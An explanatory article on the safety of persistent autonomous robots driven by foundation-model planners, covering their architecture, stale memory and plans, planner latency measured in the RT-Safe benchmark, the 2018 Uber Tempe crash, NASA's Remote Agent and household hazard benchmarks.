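# Safety of autonomous robots that sense continuously, keep plans and remember events

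## From a single model call to a robot that keeps running

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses what to do next and moves to do it, without a person directing each movement. Engineers have studied robot safety for decades, mostly on machines with few choices to make, such as factory arms that repeated a programmed path behind a barrier that kept people out of reach. Robot makers now connect their machines to foundation models (large neural networks trained on text, images and other data), which can turn an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" into a series of steps. A robot like that can work in a room nobody prepared for it, and can keep working long after the person who gave the instruction has left. Its safety then depends on which goals it still has and how old its information is, as well as on what its arm might hit.

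The simplest way to use a model is a bounded inference, which is one call with a fixed input and a fixed output. Afterwards, the system keeps nothing and stops running. For example, someone uploads a photograph of a kitchen and asks whether the hob is on. The model's answer may be wrong, and the person may burn a hand because of it, but the model will not touch the hob or rely on the same photograph an hour later.

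A persistent robot senses continuously, keeps goals and plans over time, and stores records of past events. It can store a wrong answer about the hob, use that record to make a plan, and move its arm to carry out the plan.

Many software agents also persist, calling a model in a loop and keeping notes between sessions, and a traditional factory arm can run for years without having a goal. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the new robots as combining a body, which chatbots lack, with reasoning, which classical robots lack. One of its examples of accidental harm is a humanoid that fails to predict what will happen to a full glass of milk on a tilted table. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), notes that physical harm through a chatbot usually requires a person to carry out the physical part, and that person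 may refuse or give up, whereas a robot can do that part itself.

### The parts and their speeds

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes a reference design for a robot that keeps running, with three layers and an event monitor beside them. These parts are defined by function, so a single model may fill several roles, or several programs may be needed for one.

| Part | What it does | Typical speed |
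|---|---|---|
| Planner | Turns a goal into steps; decides whether to continue, retry, change the plan, ask or stop | Several seconds to tens of seconds per decision with a frontier model |
| Skill | Carries out one step, such as grasping or navigating | About 5 to 200 updates a second for motion; object detection and path planning run on demand |
| Low-level controller | Moves the joints and keeps balance | About 50 to 1,000 updates a second |
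| Event monitor | Watches people, the robot's body and the scene for anything that cannot wait for the planner | Continuous, at a high rate |

A robot's sensors give it incomplete information. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors measure different things at different rates and with different delays. An image can show a cup's shape but leave its weight and friction unknown.

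The planner consists of a foundation model and a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. The harness assembles the model's input for each call, offers it a list of skills, checks results and maintains the memory. A robot needs that separate memory because a model's input has a size limit. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an estimate that a 128,000-token input holds only about three minutes of dense sensor history. Each call on its own still looks much like a bounded inference. The persistence comes from the harness, which adds stored goals and records to every new call. This matters for safety because a more capable model does not repair a false record in its input.

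Skills sit between the planner and the low-level controller. A call to grasp a cup may pick out the cup in the image, choose where to grip it, plan a path for the arm and execute the movement, all before the planner receives any result. The low-level controller keeps the body stable and enforces its limits. It does not wait for the planner, because the planner is too slow. During one ten-second decision, a controller running at 1,000 updates a second makes 10,000 corrections. People divide the work in a similar way. A person's grip starts to tighten about 74 milliseconds after an object begins to slip, well before any deliberation.

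The event monitor covers cases where nothing triggers the controller to react and the planner is still busy, such as when a person steps into the workspace or the user shouts. The monitor may be a small vision model, a set of fixed rules, or both. It can interrupt the planner, and under predefined safety rules it can also slow or halt the current motion directly.

### One request from start to finish

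*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* follows a simple request through all of these parts. A user asks the robot to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. The planner splits this into locating, grasping, carrying and placing. It first calls a perception skill, and the harness records which object is the cup, where it is and when the robot saw it. The planner then calls a grasping skill and checks the returned images to judge whether the grip is firm enough for transport. While the robot moves, the skills and controller handle the motion and new observations keep coming in. Finally, the planner verifies that the cup is resting on the table, in the place the user asked for.

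While the robot runs, the harness has to distinguish a past event (the gripper closed on the cup) from a current state (the cup is still in the gripper). It will always be true that the gripper closed on the cup, but the cup can slip out at any moment. If it does, a robot that confuses the event with the state will continue to the table without the cup.

Suppose the user interrupts during the grasp and asks for the blue cup instead. The event monitor detects the interjection and interrupts the planner, which sends the skill a request to pause or cancel. This request does not guarantee that the arm has stopped, so the harness must confirm that the motion has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding position before it sends a conflicting command. The planner waits for this confirmation before it checks the scene again and makes a new plan.

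On the second attempt, the grasping skill returns success for the blue cup, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The arm moved exactly as commanded and missed because the handle hid the grasp point. The planner should have the robot look from the other side and try a different grip, since repeating the same call would probably miss again.

To catch errors like this, the planner has to check four things about every call: whether the skill accepted the request, whether the motion ended, whether the intended physical effect occurred, and whether that effect gives the user what they wanted. A status message of "done" confirms only the first two. If no message arrives, the planner can't confirm even those, because a command that timed out may still have run. Repeating the command without looking could make the robot pour a second glass of water into a full one.

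Gao and colleagues use a harder task, in which the robot must also wash the cup, and this exposes two further problems. First, if the gripper closes on nothing, the cause may be an old estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip or a movement that came too late, and telling these apart takes evidence from several parts of the robot. Second, the robot can complete every movement successfully and still leave the cup dirty, so someone has to decide what counts as clean and how the robot could observe it.

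### What the physical world removes

A planner built on a foundation model works much like a coding agent, a program in which a model writes software, runs it and corrects it in a loop. Coding agents have become very good, which *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes partly to four conditions: the agent reads and writes text directly, tests check its results, it was trained on decades of public code, and its working environment is very easy to copy and reset. A robot has none of these in full. For safety, the most important differences are that a robot cannot always be paused, its actions cannot always be undone, and its results cannot always be checked automatically.

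A robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes, whereas a coding agent can think for a minute and find its files unchanged. A target that was correct when the robot began computing can therefore be out of date by the time its arm gets there.

Coding agents' mistakes are also easier to undo, because version control and snapshots can restore the earlier state, whereas a robot cannot undo a broken glass or a scalded hand. As Gao and colleagues note, a failed attempt may also leave the robot unable to continue its original plan, for example because the cup is now behind the fridge. The checks therefore have to come before the movement, and a robot that is unsure does better to choose an action it can reverse or to take another look.

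A coding agent can run tests and find out within seconds whether its program works. A robot has to observe the result of its action, judge it and sometimes measure again, and some of what it needs to know (mass, friction, contact force) isn't visible on camera. Robot builders often use vision-language models to judge the result, and these models tend to report success when the image is ambiguous. A false success is more dangerous than a false failure because the robot moves on and leaves the hazard in place.

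Software agents share some of these problems with robots. Agents that operate websites also work in an environment that changes while they act, a sent payment may not be recoverable, and software tests also miss cases. But a robot's body has no close counterpart in software. Motors heat up over hours of work and the battery voltage drops, so the same command can produce a weaker or later movement in the afternoon than in the morning. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports a simulated experiment by Cui and colleagues that kept the tasks the same and changed only hardware and set-up details, such as camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the highest severity, the pooled success rate of eight robot models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

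The lack of data and cheap test environments affects safety less directly. DROID, a well-known collection of robot demonstrations, holds about 350 hours of interaction, which took 50 people twelve months to gather. Simulators help, but they reproduce the motion of rigid objects better than they reproduce contact. As a result, a robot's rare failures may first appear in someone's home, whereas a coding agent's would have appeared during thousands of sandboxed runs.

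### Hazard, harm, risk and safe state

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, harm and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm or a hot surface. Harm is the injury or damage. Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. A hot hob is the same hazard in an empty kitchen as in one with a toddler, but the toddler makes the risk much higher. A robot can also raise the risk without introducing a new hazard, by moving things closer to an existing one.

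Gao and colleagues define safety as keeping risks within stated limits, both while a robot learns and while it operates. Someone therefore has to state the limits, and a claim that a robot is safe holds only for the use and surroundings they had in mind.

A safe state is a condition that the robot can reach and hold without unacceptable risk to anyone. Standing still is a good safe state for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but a bad one for a robot holding a pan of hot oil over the edge of a worktop. It is also harder for a two-legged robot, which has to keep working to stay upright. Agility Robotics designed its new humanoid, the Digit 5, to stop or sit down when it needs to avoid hitting someone, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Sitting is a sensible choice because it leaves the robot much less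 distance to fall.

### Why general models plan for robots, and where robots work

Before 2026, the usual way to build a capable robot was to train an action policy, a model that maps camera images and an instruction to movements, on large amounts of robot data. Such policies can be skilful, but their performance may drop when the scene or the wording of the instruction changes. General models add knowledge that no robot dataset covers well, such as where dishes belong or why the heavy box goes underneath. Until recently, they were too weak at physical reasoning for this knowledge to help much. As late as mid-2026, PAISI wrote that developers did not let language models control robots directly because it worked poorly.

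OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects its benchmark results. On RoboDojo, a simulated test of 42 manipulation tasks, Astra completed 22.48% while sending movement targets straight to the low-level controller. That put it above all 40 public policies at the time, though it had a written recipe for the tasks. A model of the previous generation scored 0.88% through the same interface. On RoboMME, which tests tasks that depend on memory, Astra reached 92.1%, against 60.8% for the best entry on the leaderboard. On RoboQuest, where the robot has to explore simulated kitchens, it reached only 23.2%. Frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, have become planners because they handle unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives, though nobody has shown that they do so reliably.

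Most working robots do not have a planner of this kind. About 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. For work outside the production line, suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for household use, according to IFR's companion release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The service figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

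About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold. IFR adds that most of their current uses are specialised and often need a person operating the robot remotely. Agility's robots work in nine customer facilities and have logged more than 65,000 operating hours, equivalent to one robot running nonstop for a little over seven years. Claims Journal reports that the earlier Digit models had to work behind physical barriers during that time. Agility expects to move into homes after establishing itself in industry, while PAISI counts at least two companies that promised to ship humanoids to homes in 2026.

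Probably very few of these machines are persistent robots in the full sense. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the AEI Team, grades autonomy from level 0, where a person controls every movement, to level 5, an unrestricted general helper. It finds no evidence of sustained, unattended work at level 4 across a broad domain. The Grid Robotics team likewise knows of no robot that has held a continuing role in an unstructured place without people stepping in to repair things. Some of the needed abilities have been shown separately. One company reports 99.1% success at folding laundry in homes its robot had not seen before, and a simulated robot with a lasting memory has worked through 25 kitchen tasks in a row, over more than three hours. There is little evidence about robots that combine these abilities, and most of it comes from simulation.

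### A kitchen at 08:25

For example, a home robot might have the standing goal of keeping a kitchen tidy. A standing goal stays in force until someone withdraws it, so the robot can pick up each cup or tray without being asked or watched.

At 08:00 the robot correctly detects that the hob is off and stores this in memory with the time. At 08:20 a person comes in and turns the hob on. At 08:25 the robot is looking for somewhere to put a plastic tray, and the hob is one of the flat surfaces in the room.

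A model that answered a single question from a photograph taken at 08:25 would have no earlier entry to consult. The robot has an entry from 08:00, which became false at 08:20.

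## Continuous sensing and decisions that arrive late

If the robot's camera had pointed at the hob at 08:20, the robot could have noticed the person turning the knob and corrected its entry straight away. The main advantage of continuous sensing is that the robot can detect a change when it happens, without anyone asking. It can also detect a person who is still far away and adjust a movement it has already started. (A camera that is always on also records everyone who passes, which is a matter for the controls on the robot's memory.) These benefits depend on the robot turning a new reading into a decision quickly enough, and planners built on frontier models need seconds to do that.

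### From a sensor reading to a decision

A single reading, such as one camera image or one sweep of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), shows where an object is. To estimate the object's motion, software links detections from successive readings into a track, a history of positions that it attributes to one object, and calculates speed and direction from the track. The software also labels the object, for example as a "pedestrian" or "bicycle", because different things tend to move differently. It uses the track and the label to predict where the object will be over the next few seconds, and the planner or a skill then chooses an action that fits the prediction.

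Each of these steps takes time, so the robot always acts on a somewhat old view of its surroundings. *TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the age of a model's advice as the time the model took to compute it plus the time since it arrived. If a model takes 5 seconds per call and starts the next call as soon as it finishes, its advice is 5 seconds old on arrival and almost 10 seconds old just before it is replaced.

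A track can also break, for example when someone walks behind a pillar, or when two people cross paths and the software mixes them up. The robot may detect the person again a moment later, but it has lost the evidence of where that person was heading.

### How a test car lost track of a pedestrian

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

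The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. The sensors kept detecting her until the crash, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
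| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

One design rule explains most of this table. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The software treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined the short new history with a typical goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle is to travel along its lane. The woman was walking steadily across the lanes, from the car's left to its right. Her successive positions would have shown this under any label, but the software stopped using them each time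 her label changed.

The car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when it predicted a collision. It needed about 27 m to stop, even with immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and this used up most of the remaining time. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Broken tracks took away most of the car's warning time, but they didn't cause the crash alone.

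After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. The simulation shows how much time early detection can provide when the later steps use it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tracking, because Uber had also removed the one-second pause and programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

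### Two dangers in a slow decision

The Tempe software updated its predictions several times a second. A planner that needs several seconds for each decision adds two further dangers.

Something can happen while the planner is still computing. For example, a robot may have stopped in a doorway to work out its next step when someone carrying a box backs into it. The robot can also finish its decision and carry out an action that suited the scene several seconds earlier. The planner may have picked a clear patch of worktop for a plastic tray, and someone has since put a hand there.

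To protect the person in the doorway, the robot needs a component that can react while the planner is busy, and to protect the hand, it needs to check the scene again just before or while the arm moves. A more accurate planner doesn't remove either danger, since its choice may have been correct for the image it received.

Outdated actions are a problem for both robot arms and mobile robots. *EagleVLA* (2026), which studies robot control on small onboard computers, found that success in its simulated manipulation tests fell as the robot's reaction time grew. For a mobile robot, a whole path may be outdated. *AsyncShield* (2026) points out that a robot following an old path from a cloud model can't respond properly to moving obstacles, however smoothly it follows the path.

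### RT-Safe: the same routes in a paused and a running world

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the two dangers separately. Its benchmark sends a simulated delivery robot along 36 routes on five city maps, among pedestrians, traffic, loose objects, trip hazards and patches of oil and water. Eight vision-language models each served as the planner, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

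At each decision, the model receives a camera image with seven numbered target points, some earlier frames and a description of the robot's position and the traffic rules. It picks one of 16 actions: seven moves of 1, 2 or 4 m, six turns, and three waits of up to 3 seconds. The robot carries out the action and queries the model again.

In the most crowded setting, every model ran each route twice from the same starting scene, once with the simulator paused while the model computed and once with pedestrians and traffic still moving during that time. Each version had 288 runs. A run counted as safe only if the robot arrived without any collision, ground hazard or traffic violation.

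| Result | Paused world | Running world |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Robot reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while the model computed | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while the robot acted | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Runs that ended in a vehicle collision | 25 | 17 |

Of the 288 runs, 57 were safe in the paused world and only 2 in the running one. Measured by arrivals alone, the robots did slightly better in the running world.

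About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still computing. Collisions during the robots' own actions also nearly doubled. Some of that increase comes from the robots making more decisions per run, but collisions per decision still rose by about half. One would expect this if some actions were out of date by the time they started.

The paused test was also a poor guide to which model would be safest in the running world. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused world, at 1.22 per run. In the running world it took about 31 seconds per decision and had 36.64 collisions per run. Fable was average in the paused world but had the fewest collisions in the running one, at 18.94 per run, and took 5.8 seconds per decision. Grok's collisions rose from 2.69 per run in the paused world to 78.36 in the running one.

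### Why more reasoning led to more collisions

Many models can do more or less reasoning before they answer, and more usually helps on hard problems. Xu and colleagues tested this by moving all eight models from their default reasoning setting to the highest one they tried. Arrivals barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%, but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run, and no run was safe.

The robot's decisions got slightly better. Collisions during its own actions fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but collisions during inference rose far more, from 34.3 to 56.1.

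Fable shows why. Its average response time went from 5.8 seconds at the default setting to 51.9 seconds at the highest. The distance a person covers in that time is just walking speed multiplied by delay:

- At 1.6 m/s, a person covers about 9 m in 5.8 seconds.
- At the same speed, a person covers about 83 m in 51.9 seconds.

A walking speed of 1.6 m/s is brisk. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated pedestrians preferred speeds between 0.6 and 1.8 m/s, and even at the slowest of these a person covers 31 m in 51.9 seconds. Someone at the far end of a large room may be standing next to the robot 5.8 seconds later, and after 51.9 seconds the image is almost useless for telling who is nearby.

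These delays also accumulate over a run. At the default setting, Fable made about 56 decisions per run, which took roughly five and a half minutes of computing in total. At the highest setting, it made about 52 decisions, which took 45 minutes. Its collisions rose from 18.9 to 64.9 per run, while the robot's progress along its route rose from 1.69 m to 1.88 m per decision.

Reasoning too little can also lead to more collisions. At its lowest reasoning setting, Fable answered in 2.8 seconds but needed twice as many decisions as at its default and had more collisions. Claude Sonnet 5 was also faster at its lowest setting, but collisions during its own actions almost tripled. GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer collisions at its highest setting than at its default, because it took only about 3 seconds longer per decision and needed far fewer decisions.

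Collisions seem to depend on the total time the robot spends deciding. Across the eight models, average response time explained 78% of the variation in collisions, and response time multiplied by the number of decisions explained 93%. Eight models are a small sample for a fit like this, and the response times also reflect the online services that ran the models. Still, the explanation is simple, and the experiments on reasoning effort mostly support it.

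### How far the result carries over to real streets

The figure of 40 collisions per run almost certainly overstates how many would happen on a real pavement, mainly because of how the simulated pedestrians behave.

About 33.5 of the 34.3 collisions per run during inference are with people. The robot makes short, separate moves and normally stands still during inference, so most of these collisions are pedestrians walking into a stationary robot. Real people usually walk around one. Xu and colleagues describe their pedestrians as scripted, and they built the benchmark on the city simulator SimWorld. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes pedestrians that turn gradually towards their next waypoint. In the simulator's main loop they respond to vehicles and traffic signals, but the paper mentions local avoidance only at intersections. Pedestrians in a related simulator, *SimWorld-Robotics*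 (2025), also follow fixed rules unless a user overrides them. Many of RT-Safe's pedestrians therefore probably did little or nothing to avoid the robot.

Tan and colleagues built a simulation where pedestrians react to a robot by slowing down, giving way or taking a detour. They compared three ways of steering the robot over 7,488 runs. When they put the same simulated people under time pressure and changed nothing else, 22.4% of the comparisons between steering methods reversed, judged by how long the robot delayed pedestrians. A language model generated the simulated people's responses, so the study didn't measure real crowds, but it shows that the choice of pedestrian behaviour can decide which steering method looks better. Polite pedestrians can also hide a robot's faults, since a robot that blocks a pavement for 50 seconds may avoid every collision only because people walk around it.

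RT-Safe's counting method further inflates the collision total. If a pedestrian stays pressed against the robot, the simulator can count the same contact several times, and longer inference leaves more time for this to happen. Repeated counting does not affect safe completion, because one contact is enough to make a run unsafe, but safe completion still depends on whether pedestrians step aside.

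A collision count is also a poor measure of how badly people would be hurt. Someone who bumps into a stationary delivery robot will probably be hurt less than someone the robot drives into. Collisions with vehicles, the worst kind in the benchmark, ended fewer runs when the world kept running than when it was paused.

The two versions also differed in their instructions. In the running world, the prompt included a warning that pedestrians would keep moving while the model reasoned and that longer moves carried more risk. The share of 4 m moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%. With shorter moves, the robot stops to compute more often, which gives people more time to run into it. The warning may therefore account for part of the increase in collisions.

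Xu and colleagues repeated eight routes with four of the models, changing the pedestrians and traffic each time. Sol averaged 21.9 collisions with a standard deviation of 2.2, while DeepSeek averaged 55.1 with a standard deviation of 19.3. Chance could therefore explain small differences in the models' rankings, but the variation is far too small to explain the main result, a twelvefold increase.

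The twelvefold figure is specific to this simulator and shouldn't be used to predict injuries. But a test that pauses the simulated world during inference can never record the collisions that would happen in that time, however common they would be in use. Tests of a slow planner therefore need to run in real time.

### What a faster layer changes

RT-Safe also leaves out the faster parts of a complete robot, such as the event monitor, so nothing can move the robot aside while the model computes or change an action the model has chosen. Its results describe what happens when a slow planner has to handle every reaction by itself.

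In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a robot with a faster layer. A navigation skill proposes paths 5 to 20 times a second, each time from new sensor readings. A slower vision-language model looks at a camera image with the paths drawn on it and picks the most sensible one, which takes a second or more. By then the skill has proposed new paths, so the robot gives a bonus to whichever current paths resemble the model's pick instead of following the pick itself.

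The bonus shrinks as the advice ages, in proportion to $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $t$ is the age of the advice and $\tau$ is usually between 3 and 5 seconds. If $\tau$ is 4 seconds, the bonus falls to about 61% of its initial value after 2 seconds and about 14% after 8 seconds. Without recent advice, the robot uses the skill's own choice.

In simulation, this robot succeeded in more than 80% of runs even when the advice arrived 5 seconds late. When it kept using the model's last choice instead, success collapsed once the delay passed 2 seconds. Peng and colleagues had deliberately weakened the skill's own decision-making to isolate the effect of the delay, so these percentages don't show how a finished product would perform. They also report that a real robot running the system moved smoothly on campus pavements with network delays of 1.5 to 3 seconds.

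Huang and colleagues trained a fast control policy to allow for the slow model's delay, without making the slow model any faster. The policy receives the current image, the slow model's older output, the age of that output, and how far the robot has moved since. During training they varied the delay between 0 and 10 seconds. The resulting robot outperformed earlier models in simulation and in the real world.

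A robot can also learn to cope with a delay without a faster layer. Xu and colleagues trained a small model in their simulator with a fixed 3-second delay before every action. On 16 unfamiliar routes in the least crowded setting, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 m, compared with 17.8 for the same model without training. It also travelled almost five times as far per decision, so it stopped to compute less often.

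The Tempe car also had a fast layer, the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The simulated system needed to begin braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, because slowing the car without fully stopping it gave her time to get clear.

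Continuous sensing helps most with corrections like this. In RT-Safe, a 4 m move lasts 2 seconds and the model can't revise it partway through, but a skill that updates 20 times a second could revise it up to 40 times. How early the robot has to react depends on the separation distance it needs, which depends on its speed and how quickly it can stop. A fast layer can steer the robot around someone who steps into its path, but it can't determine whether anyone still wants the errand done.

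## Goals and plans that outlast the moment they were given

The robot in the kitchen still has its standing goal at 08:25, although the person who set it may have left for work. Its plan for the plastic tray depends on the hob being off. The plan goes out of date if someone turns the hob on, and the goal goes out of date if someone starts laying out ingredients and no longer wants the worktop cleared. Both can happen without the robot making any mistake.

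### What a stored plan contains

The simplest plan is a list of steps. To tell whether it can still carry out a step, the robot also needs the step's preconditions (what has to be true before it starts) and its expected effects (what should be true afterwards). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends that the harness hold both for every skill, along with a time limit, the skill's behaviour if someone cancels it, and the state in which it leaves the robot for the next skill. For the tray, one stored step might look like this:

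| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the kitchen tidy, until someone withdraws this |
| Step | Set the tray down on the hob |
| Preconditions | Tray in the gripper; hob clear, off and cool (last seen at 08:00) |
| Expected effects | Tray resting on the hob; gripper empty |
| Progress | Tray picked up, not yet put down |
| If someone cancels | Keep hold of the tray and draw the arm back |
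| Make a new plan if | The hob is on, the tray slips, a person reaches in, or the step takes longer than a minute |

The harness takes each physical action through seven stages. The planner proposes the action, and the harness admits it and sends it to a skill, which executes it. The harness confirms that the motion has ended, verifies the effect, and only then records progress. If it recorded progress as soon as it sent the command, the robot could start the next step while still holding a tray in its gripper.

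Many robots store much less than this. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, trained a small vision-language model to plan for a robot that fetches and carries household objects. At every step, the model rewrites a short summary with three fields: the history, a schedule of the next three or four subtasks, and the current subtask. The next call receives this summary, the last action and the newest images, but no earlier images. The summary has no field for preconditions or for when the robot last checked them. Under one rule in the prompt, the robot counts as holding an object from a successful pick until a successful placement. This rule treats a past event as a current state, so an object the robot had dropped would still count as held.

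Replanning means changing the remaining steps of a plan while the robot is carrying it out. Common triggers are a skill that finishes or fails, a new observation, an alert from the event monitor, and something the user says. Each trigger requires another slow decision. A trigger works only if the robot observes the change, and no camera was facing the hob when the person turned the knob. For conditions out of view, the robot also needs a limit on how old its last observation can be. For example, it could look again after more than a minute.

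### How an old plan does harm

In the example of the tray on the hob, a precondition of the plan no longer holds. The robot could carry out the step perfectly and still start a fire. Checking the hob again before acting would prevent this, and there are also more formal ways to check a changed plan.

Interruptions cause a different problem, because many plans pass through a state that is safe only if a later step ends it. In one real-world run by Mi and colleagues, the robot opened a microwave door, crossed the room to fetch some bread, and came back to put it in. If someone had called it away after the first step, the door would have stayed open, which is only a nuisance. If the first step had been to heat a pan of oil, the same interruption could start a house fire, because stopping the robot doesn't turn off the hob. The harness therefore has to keep track of every such condition the plan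 has created and not yet ended, so that the robot can end it before leaving or alert someone who can.

A retry can repeat a change the first attempt already made, as with the second glass of water. It can also do damage after a real failure. A gripper that misses a glass and nudges it towards the edge of the table may push it off on the second try. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends querying the skill's status, looking at the scene again, and returning the robot and its surroundings to a safe state before any new attempt. The harness should also number the attempts, or it may attribute a late message from the first to the second.

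Withdrawing a goal is harder than cancelling a movement. Suppose the robot reaches for a half-finished jigsaw on the kitchen table, and its owner stops it and tells it to leave the kitchen alone. The harness cancels the movement, but if the standing goal is still on its list, the robot will reach for the jigsaw again the next time it checks the room. The goal may also remain in a schedule, in the planner's summary or in a note about the owner's preferences, and it has to be removed from all of them. The robot also needs to find out whether the owner meant only this morning or for good, and it should probably ask.

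### Loops that never end

A robot can also keep following a plan without making progress. Mi and colleagues describe a simulated run in which the robot had to take a dog figurine from a table to a desk with a black handle. It picked up the figurine, then made eight moves in a row between two desks without ever trying to put it down. Its summary did not record that it had already inspected both desks, so at each step the other desk still seemed worth visiting.

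The model couldn't reliably follow the prompt's instruction not to repeat the same sequence of actions, because it had no record of the repetition.

The team checked 100 runs by hand and found that 53 had failed. They attributed nine of the failures to lost memory, 25 to confusing one object with another, and 17 to leaving out a necessary action. The planner had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger model with a longer history may loop less often. Even this model, in another run, searched four cabinets in turn without returning to any.

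In the simulator, a limit of 30 steps ended every run. A standing goal has no such limit unless someone adds one, so a real robot caught in the same loop would keep crossing the room until its battery ran low, and it could hit someone on each crossing. Ordinary software can prevent this by counting actions that change nothing and calling a person after the third or fourth. Relying on the planner to notice the loop seems unwise, since the loop happens because the planner lacks the record it would need to notice it.

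### Remote Agent: replanning in space in 1999

Robots could change their own plans long before language models existed. In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the previous October to test new technology. Controllers sent Remote Agent goals instead of the usual long list of commands with exact times, and it worked out the commands on board.

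It had three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried the schedule out, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer what had broken. The schedule gave activities a range of permitted start and end times, so a small delay did not force a new plan. When something larger went wrong, the executive could try a repair, and if that failed it could ask the planner for a new schedule. The engineers tested this with simulated faults. In one, the camera would not switch off, and the planner produced a schedule that allowed for this.

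On the second day, the executive failed to turn off the ion engine when the plan required it. One of its processes had checked whether an event had happened, found that it hadn't, and suspended itself until a notification arrived. The notification came in the tiny gap between the check and the suspension, so the process kept waiting for a message that had already been sent, which blocked the command to turn off the engine. Engineers on the ground noticed the missing command and halted the experiment. They ran a shorter one three days later, and the two runs together met all the objectives.

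The fault on Deep Space 1 was in the executive, the software that kept the plan running, and not in the plan or the planner. Months of testing on the ground had not revealed it. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reported in 2000 that analysts had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years before the flight. Deep Space 1 also had advantages that a home robot lacks. Nobody was near the engine, and a team on Earth knew what the probe should be doing and when.

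### IS-Bench: removing a hazard at the right time

A planner built on a language model has to work out which of its steps are dangerous and when to deal with the danger. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested this in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 hazards, such as a bottle of oil on the hob or a power strip next to a mug that the robot is about to fill. At each step, the model receives images of the room and a record of its past actions, then picks one of 18 skills.

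Each hazard comes with a safety condition and a risky step that triggers a check of that condition. For about a quarter of the hazards, the condition must hold before the step. For example, the robot has to wipe a dirty plate before it puts an apple on it. For the rest, the robot has to restore safety afterwards, for example by turning off a hob it turned on. A test that checked only the final scene would pass a robot that put the apple on the dirty plate and cleaned the plate later.

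The team tested 16 models. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, three of the strongest scored as follows:

| Model | Finished the task | Finished it safely | Removed hazards before the risky step | Removed hazards after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |

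(The paper's text puts safe completion below 40%, but its own results table has Gemini at 42.5%.)

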